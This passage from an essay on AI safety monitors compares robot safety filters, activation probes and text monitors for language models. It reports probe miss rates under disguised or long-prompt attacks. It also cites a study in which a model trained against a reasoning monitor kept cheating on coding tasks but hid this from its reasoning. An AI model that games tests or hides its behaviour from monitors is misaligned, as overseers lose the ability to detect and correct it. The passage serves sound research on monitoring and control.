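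Missing information is only part of the explanation. Mootz and colleagues gave the same small classifier the exact position and velocity of the ball and the exact position of the block. Even with all the information it needed, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter on the safety code. It refused 55.6% when given only the ball's position and velocity, but only 30.2% when given the planner's code, which also leaves out the block. So the rate of false refusals depends on how easily a classifier can use a code, as well as on what the code contains.

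Ten or eleven of the 150 episodes with the separate encoder ended in some wall contact, compared with one or two for the jointly trained code. At least part of the difference arises because the jointly trained code stopped the ball more often, and a stopped ball can't hit a wall. But if a collision were far worse than a missed goal, an engineer might prefer the filter that stopped the ball most often, or give the separate encoder a stricter threshold.

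The separate encoder is otherwise far from independent. It receives the same camera images and the same position and velocity readings as the planner, so a dirty lens would mislead both. It also learned from the same episodes, and all three filters used the same recorded dangers for calibration. All the encoders and classifiers learned from an early, mistaken version of the labels that did not count contacts during the pushes, although the later calibration and tests did count them. The calibration data came from random pushes, so the 2% limit doesn't strictly apply to the actions a planner proposes.

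These results all come from one maze and one world model, but they weaken the objection that separating the monitor loses information. The separate monitor had more of the information it needed because its encoder did not have to serve the planner.

A monitor that has to rely on the planner's world model can at least be more cautious about its predictions. Seo and Bajcsy describe a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The camera can't show how oily the spatula is, so the same movement may succeed or flip the egg. Their filter considers a range of plausible next codes and judges the action by the worst of them. It excludes codes unlike any in the training data, since these could make every action look dangerous. On a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The filter is more cautious than the planner but still depends on the same world model, and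 it helps only with outcomes that the model treats as possible.

### Activation probes on deployed language models

The counterpart for language models is the activation probe, the kind of small classifier that Gorbett and colleagues used to judge claims. AI companies now use probes to detect dangerous requests and answers. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harm.

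Probes need little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. An earlier post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

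Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a two-stage monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also reads the text, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of monitors.

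Testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get past it. They found one serious weakness, and no method that worked on all eight test questions. That is 0.005 weaknesses per 1,000 attempts, compared with 0.009 for an older two-stage system without a probe. But at the older system's rate, we would expect only 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence of better protection, and the saving in cost is much better established.

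In the test most relevant to independence, Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe's scores on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with those of two separate language models that read the text. The probe agreed less with the larger text monitor than the smaller one did, although all three had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with the larger text monitor also stopped more attacks than combining the two text monitors. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the same exchanges they tested on, but equal weights did nearly as well. So a monitor that depends completely on the guarded model's internals can still add variety to a group of monitors.

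### Accuracy when the inputs change

Google researchers found that a simple probe can fail on prompts much longer than those it was trained on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they hid similar requests in very long prompts full of code, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them, because the average drowned out the signal from a few harmful tokens. A redesigned probe, which takes the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed 3%.

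A weighted error rate summarises performance, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. The redesigned probe scored 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini.

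The weighting hides large differences in miss rates. When another model rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the redesigned probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. On well-known tricks for bypassing safeguards, the probe missed 2% and Flash missed 9%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that no method was best under every change of input, and that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

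More training data can help. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a model from their company Reflection AI, on over a million labelled passages from long sessions. The probe also carries a memory from one token to the next. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. The probe also wrongly flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%, although the researchers had set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate data set. Most of the probe's false alarms were in sessions that contained real harm elsewhere, and some of the flagged passages looked harmful on closer inspection.

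The probe reduced the number of tokens Beam could produce per second by 0.6% with an extra graphics processor, and by 4.8% without one. In a replay of recorded attacks, it lowered the share that succeeded unnoticed from 8.3% to 0.6%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would detect attacks by someone trying to evade it.

These comparisons also don't show that access to internals makes a monitor better. The probe was trained on a million examples of this exact task, while Kimi K3 was given written instructions. On short, isolated requests, the text monitors did better when few false alarms were allowed.

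### How much do the original computations add?

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested more directly how much a monitor gains from access to the guarded model's computations. They asked models from the Qwen and Gemma families for moral judgements about stories from an online forum, and added a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor had to recognise when the hint had changed the answer. It was a small set of extra weights attached to the guarded model, and it could read everything the model had computed.

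The researchers then trained other monitors of the same kind on altered versions of the conversation. One version put the whole conversation into a single message, one added a new instruction at the start, and one paraphrased the story. These changes made the model compute something different from what had led to its answer.

Each monitor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Monitors given the original computations scored between 0.96 and 0.98, depending on the model. They scored 0.95 to 0.97 when given the same text in a single message, and 0.87 to 0.91 when given the paraphrase. Using the original computations never raised the score by more than 0.014 over the best alternative.

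Most of the useful information was in the text, as long as the same model read it again. The original computations helped more when a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour, and these may be the hardest cases for text monitors. The tests covered only medium-sized models that answered with a single token and no written reasoning. A model that reasons for a long time or tries to hide something might leave more useful information in its activations than in its text.

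*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike the training set, performing about as well as medium-sized language models. But *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a probe that scores 0.998 may have learned to recognise something that merely accompanied the malicious examples, such as their format, rather than the malicious content itself.

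The case for probes therefore rests more on the fact that they take little compute and make different errors than on privileged information. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the flagged activity and an agent that investigates it.

A probe's dependence on the guarded model should matter more for some dangers than for others. If a user asks for help with a weapon, the model has to represent the topic to give a useful answer, so its activations probably contain the information a probe needs. If the model makes an honest mistake, such as overlooking that a command will delete the only backup, its activations may contain no trace of the danger. The probe would then be in the same position as the filter on the planner's code.

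### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers may also want to use the monitor's verdicts to train the guarded system to propose fewer dangerous actions. Alfano and colleagues, for instance, are interested in whether probe scores could serve as a training signal. But such training favours dangerous actions that the monitor misses over those it catches.

Suppose a model proposes 10,000 dangerous actions in some period, and the monitor catches 9,500 and misses 500. Training penalises every caught action until such actions are a hundred times rarer. In a period of the same length, the model now proposes 95 dangerous actions that the monitor catches and still about 500 that it misses. Dangerous proposals have fallen by 94%, but the share the monitor catches has dropped from 95% to 16%, and accidents are as frequent as before. If the missed actions also help the model score well on its task,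 training will make them more common, and accidents will increase.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of effect in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers for a high score from a smaller model and scored the same answers with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

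Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The original's score, measured from its starting value, followed

d(α − βd) when the system picked the best of n answers, and

d(α − β ln d) when it learned by reinforcement.

The constants α and β are fitted to each case. Roughly, α is how much optimisation helps at first, and β is how quickly the imitation's errors reduce that benefit. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the true score there is 1. Picking the best of about 22,000 moves d to 3 and lowers the true score to 0.75, even though the imitation gives each chosen answer a higher score. Larger imitations trained on more data could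 withstand more optimisation before the true score fell.

A more recent case involves a monitor in the strict sense. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to read another's written reasoning and detect cheating on programming tasks. This worked well as long as the verdicts weren't used in training. When the researchers trained the model being monitored for long enough with a penalty for flagged reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, so the monitor missed it.

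One precaution is to keep a second monitor out of training. In the example above, if this monitor misses 10% of all dangerous actions, it would catch 90% of the 500 that the first one misses, provided that their misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.25, it would catch only about 57% of the 500. Training against one monitor thus weakens every other monitor that shares its blind spots. The relevant independence is between the monitor that trains the system and the one that guards it in use.

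### Controllers that learn with their own certificate

In robotics, some developers go further and train the controller and its safety check together. The check is a certificate, a function that is supposed to prove the controller safe. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, study certificates in the form of barrier functions, which Capone and colleagues also used. A barrier function B has to meet three conditions:

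1. B is zero or more in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero or more, its rate of change is at least −B.

The third condition limits how fast B can fall, and that limit shrinks to zero as B does. If B starts at zero or above, it therefore never becomes negative. Since B is negative in every unsafe state, the machine never reaches one.

A joint training method adds up how badly the conditions fail at a sample of states and adjusts both networks to reduce the total. The controller may become safer, or the certificate may change to suit the controller. If the three conditions hold everywhere, the proof is valid however the two networks were trained, even though joint training looks like the worst case for independence. Sha's check on a sorted list is likewise valid whatever program did the sorting. But training checks the conditions only at the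 sampled states, so it can't establish that they hold everywhere.

The gap can be large. In one test, a simulated delivery drone flew among 1,024 others. After joint training, it spent 6% of its time in unsafe states, and the certificate's third condition held only 45% of the time. Yu and colleagues then added an outside monitor that did not learn. It checked the drone every tenth of a second over 1,000 flights and recorded each state where the drone was unsafe or the certificate broke one of its conditions. They retrained both networks on those states.

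| | Time in unsafe states | Time the third condition held |
|---|---|---|
| After joint training | 6.0% | 45% |
| Retrained on unsafe states only | 3.4% | not reported |
| Retrained on unsafe states and broken conditions | 0.9% | 91% |

For a two-minute flight, this reduces the time in unsafe states from about seven seconds to one. Checking the certificate helped even though it was often wrong, because a broken condition can reveal a problem before the drone gets into danger. The better result also needed fewer recorded states, 548 instead of 878.

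The monitor's findings serve as training data here, but the monitor applies the definition of safety and the three conditions directly, so the networks have no errors in a learned reward to exploit. The monitor can still miss states the drone did not visit in the monitored flights and anything that happens between observations. The repaired certificate still broke the third condition 9% of the time, so it does not prove the controller safe. Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that a repair makes a controller safer, although they never saw one make it less safe. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.
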